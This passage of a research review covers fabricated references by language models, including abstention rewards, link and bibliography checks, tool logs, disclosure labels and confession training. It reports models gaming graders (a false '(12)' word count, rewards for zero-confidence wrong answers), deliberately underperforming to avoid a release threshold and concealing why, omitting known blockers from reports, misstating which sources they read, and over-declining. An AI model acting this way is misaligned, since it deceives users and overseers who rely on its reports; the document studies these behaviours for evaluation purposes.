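The right-or-wrong reward gave the most correct answers, but it also increased wrong answers and stopped the model from declining to answer. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered correct ones by about one percentage point. The drop in correct answers was larger with a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

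This version of R-Tuning, an older method, trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. Llama gave fewer wrong answers after this training, but the answers it still gave were no more likely to be correct than before, as we'd expect if it declined at random. Fine-tuning itself can also harm recall, which may explain part of this result. R-Tuning worked better on Qwen, raising the share of its answers that were correct from 27% to 46%.

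Rewarding models for declining can also make them decline too often. *KARL* (2026) describes models that began to do this early in training and never recovered. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all of them earn the same reward, so the model gets no training signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of such collapses as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

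One alternative, credited in that paper to Damani and colleagues, rewards correct answers and also makes the model state its confidence. The model loses (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It loses 0.81 for a wrong answer given with 90% confidence, but only 0.01 for the same answer given with 10% confidence. The reward for a correct answer has to outweigh this penalty. Otherwise the model could score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which carries no penalty, than by trying to answer correctly.

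Developers can also let the user set the threshold for answering. *TIAR* (2026) mentions a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level t between 0 and 1, and declining earns 2t − 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, declining earns 0.5, while a guess with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.2 on average. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

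In long answers, a model can also avoid errors by leaving things out. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models trained against hallucination learned to include less information. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), strict rewards for supported statements made answers safer but less informative, while rewards for coverage alone brought back unsupported statements. Combining the two rewards worked best in the two small models tested.

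These results come from questions and long answers in general, so the size of the effect on fabricated references is unknown. References would be fairly easy to score automatically by searching a publication index. But if a model were rewarded only for citing papers that exist, it could earn the reward by citing the same famous paper every time. The reward would also have to depend on relevance, which is harder to check.

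### Guessing without a plan to deceive

Suppose a model has some internal sign that a title is invented. Scoring that only marks answers right or wrong gives no credit for acting on that sign. Over many examples, training favours ignoring it, and the finished model presents the title as real. This is misrepresentation, even if the model has no plan to deceive and its developers did not want this result.

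Wei and colleagues' results suggest that training can suppress this kind of useful information. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama before any added training and kept the most common one. With more samples, Llama gave fewer wrong answers and declined more often. After supervised fine-tuning or training with a right-or-wrong reward, it almost never declined, and taking more samples helped much less. However, only the tester sees whether the samples agree.

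Naboulsi trained a linear probe to detect fabricated citations from the internal activations of a small post-trained Llama. The probe reached an AUC of 0.886 on citations from questions not used in training. A rough measure of question difficulty reached only 0.522, so the probe was probably detecting more than obscurity. But Naser's text-only classifier did about as well as the probe, so the probe may have detected little more than wording.

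Naboulsi therefore does not claim that the model is being deceptive. We would also expect fabricated citations from a model that has no representation of the difference between real and invented references. Such a model may have learned only to answer requests for sources with sources. Training would then not have overridden anything the model knew, and the model would be fabricating citations out of ignorance and obedience.

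Another defence, that an invented reference is just a guess on an exam, is weak. Kalai and colleagues describe models as always being in exam mode, and a student who guesses on a multiple-choice test deceives nobody, because the examiner knows that some answers are guesses. But a user who asks for sources hasn't agreed to exam rules. Kalai and colleagues themselves compare models to students who bluff on written exams.

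Kalai and Vempala use a much broader sense of lying. They say that if the training text contains only facts, any false statement contradicts it, so their formula also gives a minimum rate of "lies". But the model can't tell the false statements in their proof from true ones, so it is ignorant, however often it produces them.

Learned guessing may also come to involve planning. Naboulsi describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because they were easy to cheat on. The model reasoned about how its work would be graded, and its misbehaviour spread well beyond those tasks. The experiment didn't involve citations, but it suggests that rewards can teach a model to try to please the grader.

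To test how rewards affect the references a model gives, a tester could train two copies of the model on the same requests, one with right-or-wrong scoring and the other with a penalty for invented references. Linear probes could then show whether the copies have different information or differ only in what they disclose, as in the comparison between prompts that demand ten references and prompts that allow fewer.

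### Judging a claimed improvement

A developer who reports a lower fabrication rate may have a model that recalls more papers, one that recognizes its inventions better, or one that simply declines more. Suppose an old model answers 100 requests with 60 real references and 40 fabricated ones. Three new models all do better on fabrication:

| Model | Real | Fabricated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
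| Old | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 55 | 10 | 35 |
| C | 85 | 15 | 0 |

The models can be compared on a graph with real references supplied on the horizontal axis and fabricated ones on the vertical axis. A model that refuses everything is at the origin, and a straight line connects that point to the old model. Declining at random moves a model down this line, because it loses real and fabricated references in the same proportion. Model A is on the line, so its fabrication rate has halved without any sign that it can tell which references to withhold. B and C are well below the line, which is a real improvement.

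The plot alone can't distinguish B from C, so the tester should also require each model to answer every request. If B returns to about 60 real and 40 fabricated references, it recalls no more papers than the old model but had been declining mostly when it would have fabricated a reference. C would stay at 85 and 15, because it has learned more. Only B's improvement is evidence of greater honesty. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) raises the same question about whether a change in incentives alters a model's ability or only its threshold for answering.

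The biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues provides data for such a plot. Per 100 responses, Claude Opus 4.6 supplied about 81 real works and 18.5 fabricated ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half the time, supplied 38 real and 10.2 fabricated, which puts it close to the line from the origin to Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied more real works than Opus 4.6 (84) and fewer fabricated ones (13).

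Counting every real reference on the horizontal axis can set too low a standard, because a real reference can still contain errors or be irrelevant to the request. Topaz and colleagues found that, among the five models released in 2026, 31.8% of responses were correct in every bibliographic field they checked, while 35.3% were fabricated. A tester should plot fully correct references separately and check at least a sample for relevance.

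Neither axis measures how many real references are worth giving up to avoid one fabricated one. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) considers the accompanying error rate before treating a drop in the number of answers as a failure. The penalty L makes the tradeoff explicit in a score equal to the number of real references minus L times the number of fabricated ones. At a penalty of 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score 84.4 − 3 × 13.0 = 45.4 per 100 responses. At a penalty of 9, it would score −32.6, so a user who chose that penalty would be better off with a model that always declined, which would score 0.

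One point per model can still mislead, since a different prompt might move it. A better test uses several thresholds in turn, such as 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and joins the points into a curve. A model that has only become more cautious moves along its old curve. If the new curve is lower, the model fabricates fewer references while supplying the same number of real ones.

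## Adding search and automatic reference checks

Developers can also reduce fabricated references without retraining a model, by giving it search results or database records to cite from. A model that cited only works it had found this way would not need to invent any. But in practice, an invented reference can still get in at every step, from the query to the final check.

### From the query to the finished reference

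A model that doesn't search can rely only on its memory. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models that could search the web. GPT-5.3 used search on 140 of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it on 825.

Training with search may also lead models to fabricate more references when search is off. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares pairs of older and newer models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, released in 2025 and 2026 and tested without internet access. The newer models gave far more references, and the number of fabricated ones per response rose in every pair. Training with search tools may have taught the newer models to back up their answers with sources, and they kept doing so when they couldn't look any up, but this explanation is a conjecture.

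When a model searches, the results may cite works that don't exist. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent paper that has 43 citations in Google Scholar. ChatGPT said the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social-media post by the supposed authors. A model misled by such a page has some evidence for the reference, so its mistake is closer to ignorance than to misrepresentation.

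The model can then pick the wrong paper from the search results, or pick the right one and get the details of the reference wrong. Long reports add another risk, because the model may write the text first and attach the sources later, when it has to work out again where each claim came from. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026), only 6 of 11,241 units of text in research agents' first drafts contained a web address.

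### Links that probably never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, by Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch, counts bad links rather than bad references. Its main comparison covers 23,269 links from ten systems that answered a set of 100 research questions. Eight were models with web search, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report.

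The researchers called a link dead if it returned an error or failed to load. They then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they classed the link as hallucinated.

| System | Links | Dead, % | Dead and never archived, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
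| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |

All ten systems are old, so these rates may not hold for current ones. Gemini's agent gave an average of 113 links per question, about 15 of which had probably never existed.

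Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented links at a lower rate than six of the eight search models. One agent's poor result does not show that agents do worse in general.

A dead link with no archived copy isn't always invented. The archive misses many real pages, and a small error in copying a real address could produce the same result. The cited work may also exist at another address, which would make the bad link a metadata error. But none of the roughly 110 dead links from the four GPT models had an archived copy, while about two thirds of those from OpenAI's agent did. Pages going offline can't easily explain that difference, so the GPT models probably made up at least some of the addresses instead of copying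 them from search results.

The same paper reports that 8.2% of another 168,021 links were dead. Those links came from the search tools' records rather than the text of the models' answers, so the figure mainly shows how many search results no longer work.

The researchers also built a tool, urlhealth, that checks whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy. They let three models use it to correct their own links on 435 questions. The reported share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

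The detailed results for GPT-5.1 are not as good. Of its final links, 2.4% were dead (0.6% with an archived copy and 1.8% without). A further 19.7% gave no clear result, often because websites block automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of such links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds here, it adds about two percentage points to the total.

The model also has to act on what the tool reports. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 48 links that were probably invented remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. Even a model that uses the tool well can pass the check by replacing an invented link with any page that loads, relevant or not.

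### Fabricated details and corrupted ones

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash fill in references when they have search. The models received the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and had to write an entry for each in BibTeX, a standard reference format with a labelled field for each detail. Because every request named a real paper, the test doesn't measure how often models invent a work.

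Of 23,103 details, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.0% belonged to a different record and 1.8% matched no source. The last figure may be too high, because an automatic judge labelled the details, and a person who rechecked 158 that it had called fabricated agreed on only 98.

When models can search and are looking for a real paper, they rarely make details up, but they often omit or garble them. Only 50.9% of the 2,793 entries were correct in every field. Just 14 entries had three or more details from a different record.

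Accuracy on citation details was 92.7% for famous papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for recent ones. The models searched in 97.4% of cases, so a failure to search explains little of the gap. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that models often find the right paper and then reconstruct its details from memory, but they acknowledge that their data can't separate copied details from remembered ones. Search engines may instead have poorer information about new papers.

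The study tested two designs for repairing the entries with clibib, a program that fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases. In the first, the model had to find the paper's identifier and call the program itself, which raised GPT-5's share of fully correct entries from 46.1% to 69.2% and Claude's from 53.0% to 70.4%. In the second, software fetched the record and the model only had to merge it with its earlier entry. Across all three models, this raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. The models introduced errors into 0.8% of the previously correct details in the second design, compared with 4.8% in the first.

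The second design had an unfair advantage, though, because its software looked up each paper by the web address or DOI stored in the benchmark. A user who knows only the title wouldn't have that information.

### Letting software copy the record

In both designs, the model still writes the final entry. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, removed that step for papers in DBLP, a computer-science bibliography:

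1. The user gives an informal citation, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025".
2. The model searches DBLP and picks a record.
3. The model passes the record's identifier to a program.
4. The program downloads the record and writes it straight into the bibliography file, so the model never retypes the authors, title or page numbers.

Szeider tested this on 104 vague citations, three times each, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the average percentage of citations with each result.

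| Result | Web search only | Model searches DBLP and writes the entry | Program copies the DBLP record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Right paper, incomplete details | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Right paper, false details | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Not found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The false details in the first column were plausible. For example, the model changed the unfamiliar name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad.

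Copying DBLP's records eliminates incomplete and false details by design, because Szeider also used those records as the correct answers, so an error in DBLP would have counted as correct. Every paper in the test was also in DBLP, which makes the task easier than compiling a real bibliography. Copying did not help the model choose the right paper, and about one citation in six still pointed to the wrong paper.

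The same idea works for a whole answer. In a design that Tay describes, every retrieved passage carries an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier after a claim. A program then confirms that the identifier belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the full reference. *Wayfinder* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide which documents a search agent should remember. If I is the set of identifiers that the model cites and D the set of documents that its searches returned, the program keeps only

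C = I ∩ D.

An invented identifier isn't in D, so it drops out.

Checking each citation's identifier against a database prevents fabricated references only if every work in the database is real. The program must also block references that the model types out itself, since a sentence such as "Smith showed this in 2019" has no identifier to check. Identifier checks can't prevent quotation errors, because a model can attach a valid identifier to a claim that the cited passage contradicts.

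The model also has to decline when the database has no suitable work. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can run themselves, reports a test with web search on, using 80 nonexistent DOIs and descriptions of 20 papers that weren't in the assistant's collection. The assistant never cited an invented document as part of its collection with any of the three models tested. It correctly declined in 98% and 100% of cases with two of the models and in at least 72% with the third. Zero failures in 100 attempts is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

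### Checks that need no database

A user can also look for warning signs without searching an index. In Naser's audit of ten models, titles given by at least three models matched a real paper 95.6% of the time, and titles that one model repeated across runs did so 88.9% of the time.

Naser calls the first result a 5.8-fold improvement (95.6/16.5). But the 16.5% covers only titles that a single model gave, so this compares the titles that pass the check with the worst of those that fail it. A user who did no filtering would keep all the references, and 58.3% of those in the audit matched a real paper, so the gain is closer to 1.6-fold (95.6/58.3). Even this is rough, because the agreement figures count each title once, while the 58.3% counts a title every time a model gave it.

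Some of Naser's prompts gave every model the same list of candidate papers and asked it to pick five, which may also distort the agreement figures. Models that choose from the same list will often agree, and their choices will be real. The audit's totals probably include these references, since its two open-ended prompts produced invention rates of 55.0% and 74.1%, both well above the overall 41.7%. If the agreement and repetition figures include them too, both checks would do worse on references recalled from memory.

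Naser doesn't report how many real references the checks discard, but we can estimate it for repetition. Let u be the share of real titles before filtering. Titles that appeared in only one run were real 28.6% of the time, so the share of titles that pass is

x = (u − 0.286)/(0.889 − 0.286),

and the share of real titles that the check throws away is

(1 − x) × 0.286/u.

With u at 58.3%, the check discards about 25% of the real titles. But real titles recur more often than invented ones, so counting each title once should lower u. If u were 40%, the check would discard about 58% of the real titles.

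Requiring three models to agree would also reject titles that exactly two models gave, although 87.4% of those were real. Most pairs of models had 15–25% of their combined titles in common. At 20%, two models with equally long lists share only a third of each list (2 × 0.20/1.20). The check probably rejects the less famous real papers, which a user is least likely to know already. Agreement between related models is also weaker evidence that a paper is real. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had 54% of their combined titles in common.

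Naser's third check is the text-only classifier described earlier (AUC 0.876). It misclassified about 21% of references, but we don't know how many of those were real. On models it hadn't seen in training, its AUC ranged from 0.916 for GPT-4o mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. It relies partly on how models write author lists. Only 5% of the references labelled as invented used "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. A model that added "et al." to its invented references could therefore escape detection without inventing fewer references.

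These checks are most useful for deciding which references to look up first. Deleting every reference that fails them would remove many real papers.

### What tool logs add

As retrieval makes fabricated references rarer, testers have to pay more attention to whether real sources support the claims that cite them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of reports from seven systems with the documents each report cited. An automatic judge scored each conclusion from 1 (not overstated) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On all four sets of questions, at least 22% of every system's conclusions scored 3 or higher. For Gemini's deep research agent, the share was 85–93%.

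The judge's scores are only a rough guide, since a human annotator agreed with 62% of those that were 3 or more. An overstated conclusion is a broader fault than a quotation error, because it usually rests on several sources. But a search of publication indexes would miss both kinds of error.

Systems with search also leave a tool log of the searches they ran, the results they received and the pages they opened. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458 (2%).

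These logs can provide better evidence about honesty than references invented from memory. When a model invents a reference from memory, the tester has to infer whether it had any information that the reference was false. When the model uses search tools, the search results and the pages it opened are in its input. If it says it read a paper in full but the log shows it never opened the paper, it has misrepresented its own actions. The earlier tests with broken search tools rely on the same kind of evidence.

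However, citing a page without opening it isn't enough to show misrepresentation. Luna's search results typically contained 585 characters of text from each page, which may be enough to support a simple claim. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how search agents choose their sources, each result contained up to 10,000 characters, so the agent could read much of a page without opening it. A citation also doesn't always imply that the writer read the whole source, as the debate over human copying showed. The tester therefore needs the text that the search returned as well as the list of opened pages.

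| What the log contains | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|
| The source is in no search result | The model recalled or invented it, and an index search can help show which |
| The page is unopened, but the returned text supports the claim | The citation has support, though the model may have missed qualifications elsewhere on the page |
| The page is unopened, and the returned text doesn't support the claim | The model relied on memory or a guess, and misrepresents the claim if it presents it as a finding from its search |
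| The page is open and contradicts the claim | The model misread the page or misrepresented it, and the log can't show which |
| The model says it read a page that it never opened | The model misrepresented what it did |

Even when a model has opened the page it cites, the page may not have influenced its answer. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch cite a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations were "post-rationalized", meaning the model had answered from memory and then cited a document that seemed to match.

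Singha Roy and colleagues also tested whether models overstate their conclusions because they haven't read their sources. They turned search off and gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited. The share of Sonnet 5's conclusions that scored 3 or more fell only from 61% to 51%. Telling the model to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, without giving it the full text, lowered the share to 44%, and doing both lowered it to 25%. For Luna, the share fell from 29% to 23% with the documents, 26% with the instructions and 12% with both.

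Even with the full text in their input, both models overstated many conclusions until they received the extra instructions, so missing information explains only part of the overstatement. The models may not have recognised the overstatements, since a model can overlook a qualification in a long document.

A tester could use the same approach for individual references by repeating a request and telling the model to cite only pages it has opened. If the model then opens the pages it had first cited without opening, or leaves them out, it can keep track of which pages it has opened. A false claim to have read a page would be hard to attribute to ignorance in that case.

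## Requiring models and authors to disclose unverified references

A model that has run no search can still give a reference honestly if it warns the user that nobody has checked it. Suppose a chatbot had cited the nonexistent Schleider article and added, "I recalled this from memory and haven't confirmed that it exists." Someone searching an index would still count the reference as fabricated, but the model would not have misrepresented anything, because its warning was true.

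Disclosure can also come later, when a model reports after answering that it made something up, or an author states that AI helped to write a paper. These disclosures make an invented reference easier to find if somebody acts on them, but they don't remove it.

### What a label has to convey

A label is honest only if it matches the information the model has. "Unverified" is accurate for any reference that a model recalls without searching. It is misleading if the model has information that the title is invented, because readers will assume that the work probably exists and just hasn't been checked. "Details may not be exact" is worse, since it suggests that the paper is real and only something like a page number is wrong.

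Software could label a reference "recalled from memory" without relying on the model's judgement, because the tool log records whether a search returned the work. The label would always be true, but in an answer written without search it would appear on every reference, so readers couldn't use it to decide which to check first.

A model has to judge which references are doubtful in order to label them, and models differ widely in how well they do this. If GPT-5.4's flags in the test by Kim and colleagues were used as labels, each would multiply the odds that a reference is faulty by 3.4 (76.7/22.8). Each of DeepSeek-V3.2's flags would multiply the odds by only 1.3. The test didn't cover references that the model itself had invented, and labels on those could be more or less accurate.

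Developers can also discourage labels by accident, as with the "non-disclosure" instruction not to claim access to memorized training documents.

### Whether readers act on a label

There is little evidence on how readers respond to such disclosures. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) reports a pilot study in which six people answered quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Some answers included the words "I'm not sure", and some linked to an unrelated page instead of a relevant one. Participants could click a button to see the source but couldn't search elsewhere. They then accepted or rejected the answer.

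The warning raised the share of sources that participants opened from 30% to 70%. When they opened a source, they accepted 58% of answers if it was relevant and 16% if it was unrelated. The warning had a much smaller effect on acceptance across all answers, whether or not participants opened the source. It lowered acceptance by 10 percentage points when the source was unrelated and by about 7 when it was relevant. With 60 answers in each group, a 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, before accounting for there being only six participants.

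The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Participants accepted 66 of the 120 answers with an unrelated source, but only about 10 of the 64 whose source they had opened. They must therefore have accepted nearly all of the other 56. The same subtraction for answers with a relevant source gives an acceptance rate of about 62% when the source was unopened. These two rates should be similar, since people who hadn't opened a source should have had no way to tell whether it was relevant. Averaging by participant could account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

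The unrelated links led to real pages, so this fault was closer to a quotation error than to a fabricated reference. Readers could discover it with one click, but they may give up searching for an invented paper before they can confirm that it doesn't exist.

Even so, suppose readers check 70% of the references labelled as unverified and 30% of the others. Suppose also that a model supplies 100 references, 40 of them fabricated, and that checking a fabricated reference always exposes it. The middle row below assumes that the model labels its references as accurately as GPT-5.4 flagged them.

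| Which references carry a label | References checked | Inventions exposed | Inventions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12 | 28 |
| Those the model doubts | 48 | 24 | 16 |
| All | 70 | 28 | 12 |

Labelling every reference exposes the most fabricated references, but only if readers still check 70% of references when all of them carry the same warning, which seems unlikely. Selective labels make better use of readers' time because about half of the checks expose a fabricated reference, compared with 40% in the other two rows.

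The model invented 40 references in every row, so its fabrication rate never changed. Testers should therefore count the inventions it labelled as unverified separately from those it presented as real. They should also report how many real references it labelled as unverified, because a model could bring its count of unlabelled inventions to zero by labelling every reference.

### Rewarding a confession separately

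OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own faults. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession", which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

A model can lose reward during training for admitting a fault in its answer. OpenAI avoids this by having the model confess in a separate output, which a separate reward model scores only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, which depends on correctness, style, helpfulness and so on. A model that cheats and then admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip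 line on which the model can turn itself in.

Unlike rewarding models for declining to answer, requiring disclosure leaves the incentive to guess in place. OpenAI acknowledges this limit: "They do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it."

The model could in principle deceive the confession judge too. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the reward, because a model that cheated can point to the evidence. If a false denial fools the judge half the time and a documented admission convinces it 90% of the time, admitting earns more reward on average.

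OpenAI tried this with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then printed "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words. Annotations like this misled the judge, which became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100% in cases where the model had failed the task. In its confession about the letter, the model wrote that it had missed the counts.

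A DOI on an invented reference is like the false "(12)", since both suggest a check that nobody made. But the argument for honest confessions is weaker for references. A judge can count the words in a sentence once the model has pointed to it. Without a search, the judge can't tell whether a paper exists or the model made it up, so a false denial might score as well as an admission.

Giving the judge access to publication indexes would help, but then the developer could penalise inventions in the answer directly. OpenAI similarly says that it wouldn't need a confession if it knew for certain that a model had broken a rule. Confessions would be more useful for questions an index search can't answer, such as whether the model relied on a source or added it afterwards.

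### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke faults such as cheating, scheming and hallucination. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of all responses. That figure would also be low for a model that seldom misbehaved but never confessed, so the share of faults that the model admits is more informative.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model admitted at least half of its faults in 11 of 12 tests. It also gives combined results for the five tests of hallucination:

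| Response | Confessed, % of responses | Did not confess, % of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a hallucination | 39.2 | 2.9 |
| Contained none | 11.0 | 42.2 |

On these figures, the model admitted 93% of its hallucinations (39.2/42.1). It also confessed to hallucinating in 21% of the responses that contained no hallucination (11.0/53.2). The correction used earlier for disowned references gives (0.93 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.91, so a general tendency to confess explains little of the result. But the four shares add up to only 95.3%. If the rest were all hallucinations that the model didn't admit, the admission rate would be 84%.

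Neither account mentions testing for fabricated references, so the 93% can't be read as the share of invented references that a model would admit. OpenAI found that nearly all the missing confessions came from genuine confusion, often because the model hadn't recognised its mistake, so a missing confession doesn't prove concealment. A model can't disclose that a title is invented if it has no information that it is.

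abhishuoza, a blogger who reproduced the method with a model of about 8 billion parameters, likewise found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to verify its own work. They survived instructions that pushed against honesty, except for an explicit jailbreak, a prompt written to override the model's training.

Barak and colleagues later examined how training changes confessions. Another model sorted the confessions by whether they admitted that the fault had broken an instruction, mentioned the fault elsewhere, expressed doubt, left the fault out or denied it. After training, clear admissions became more common and expressions of doubt less common. The trend reversed in one test, which told the model that a score above 50% would prevent its release. The model sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, and in most of the failed confessions it admitted giving them but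 not that it had done so to stay below the limit.

A confession such as "Some of these references may be wrong" could be incomplete in the same way, because it leaves out whether the model misremembered the references or made them up to fill a list.

Still, a confession has one advantage over follow-up questions in a new session because it comes in the same conversation, where the model can draw on the activations it had while writing. Barak and colleagues wonder whether this makes a model's confessions about its own answers more accurate than its confessions about another model's answers, but they hadn't yet tested it. References would suit such a test. If a model flagged its own fabricated references more often than equally obscure ones fabricated by another model, and rejected real papers equally often in both sets, it would probably be using more than the references' wording.

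### Obstacles that models leave out

Ordinary reports can also omit problems a model has run into. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". In a summary reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that the two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

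OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports these omissions in two tests with obstacles such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced them.

The tests resemble a request for verified references when the search tool is broken, though they don't measure invented references. The instructions can only change how the model works around a missing file and what it tells the user. If a model mentions the missing file only when told to report problems, ignorance is a poor explanation for leaving it out otherwise. A tester could run the same comparison with a broken search tool, and check the log to make sure that the model met the error both with and without the instruction to report problems.

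Results from such tests may not carry over to normal use, because a model might report obstacles more carefully when it detects a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as this trend continues.

### Rules for authors

A statement that AI helped with a paper doesn't show which references a model supplied or whether anyone checked them. It also wouldn't narrow the search for fabricated references much. At the early 2026 rate, one paper in 277 contains a fabricated reference. If the 89% of biomedical papers with signs of AI-assisted writing all carried such a statement, and they included every paper with a fabricated reference, the rate among them would be only about one in 247.

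arXiv's 2026 policy requires authors to check a model's output, whether or not they disclose using it. Tay reports that they face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to do so. Hallucinated references count, as do a chatbot's comments left in the text and placeholder data that nobody replaced. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept any further paper before the author can post it on arXiv. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced this in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, and also explained it in an interview with *Nature*.

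The high standard of proof protects authors who cite obscure works, which automated checks often flag by mistake. It also leaves some invented references outside the rule, because a nonexistent work such as the Van der Geer paper can enter a reference list without any AI. The policy may also discourage disclosure, because an author who states that a model compiled the references has supplied part of the evidence for a ban. Most invented references pass moderation, so enforcement depends on somebody noticing them later.

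Publishers can retract the work later. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it couldn't verify 25 of the book's 46 references.

Courts have penalised lawyers for failing to check. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, quotes an order by Andrew Gordon, a federal judge in Nevada. After the other side pointed out AI hallucinations in their motion, the plaintiff's lawyers played down the errors and later filed a corrected version. It still cited one case that does not exist and another that does not address the point at issue (a quotation error).

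The judge struck the filings and ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to pay the other side's legal fees. One lawyer argued that the motion stood even without the two cases. The judge answered that if other cases supported the claim, the lawyers should have cited those. The judge also penalised the lawyers who had not used the AI, partly because they were supposed to double-check the citations and the other side's brief should have alerted them. They told the court they hadn't read that brief.

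The court and arXiv don't have to decide whether the people responsible were lying. A person can check a reference before submitting it, so a rule can penalise avoidable ignorance as well as misrepresentation. The same approach works for a model with a search tool. It works less well for a model answering from memory, which can label a reference as unverified but can't look it up.

### Testing whether a rule works

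Tay and Masnick give no before-and-after figures, so there is no sign yet of whether the ban or the sanctions reduced invented references. A simple comparison of arXiv before and after the ban could mislead, because the rate was already rising. It would be better to compare the change on arXiv with the change on a similar server that has no such ban:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁),

where A is the rate of invented references on arXiv, B the rate on the other server, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Suppose arXiv's rate rose from 0.40% to 0.45% while the other server's rose from 0.20% to 0.30%. The estimated effect would be a reduction of 0.05 percentage points, even though arXiv's own rate had gone up.

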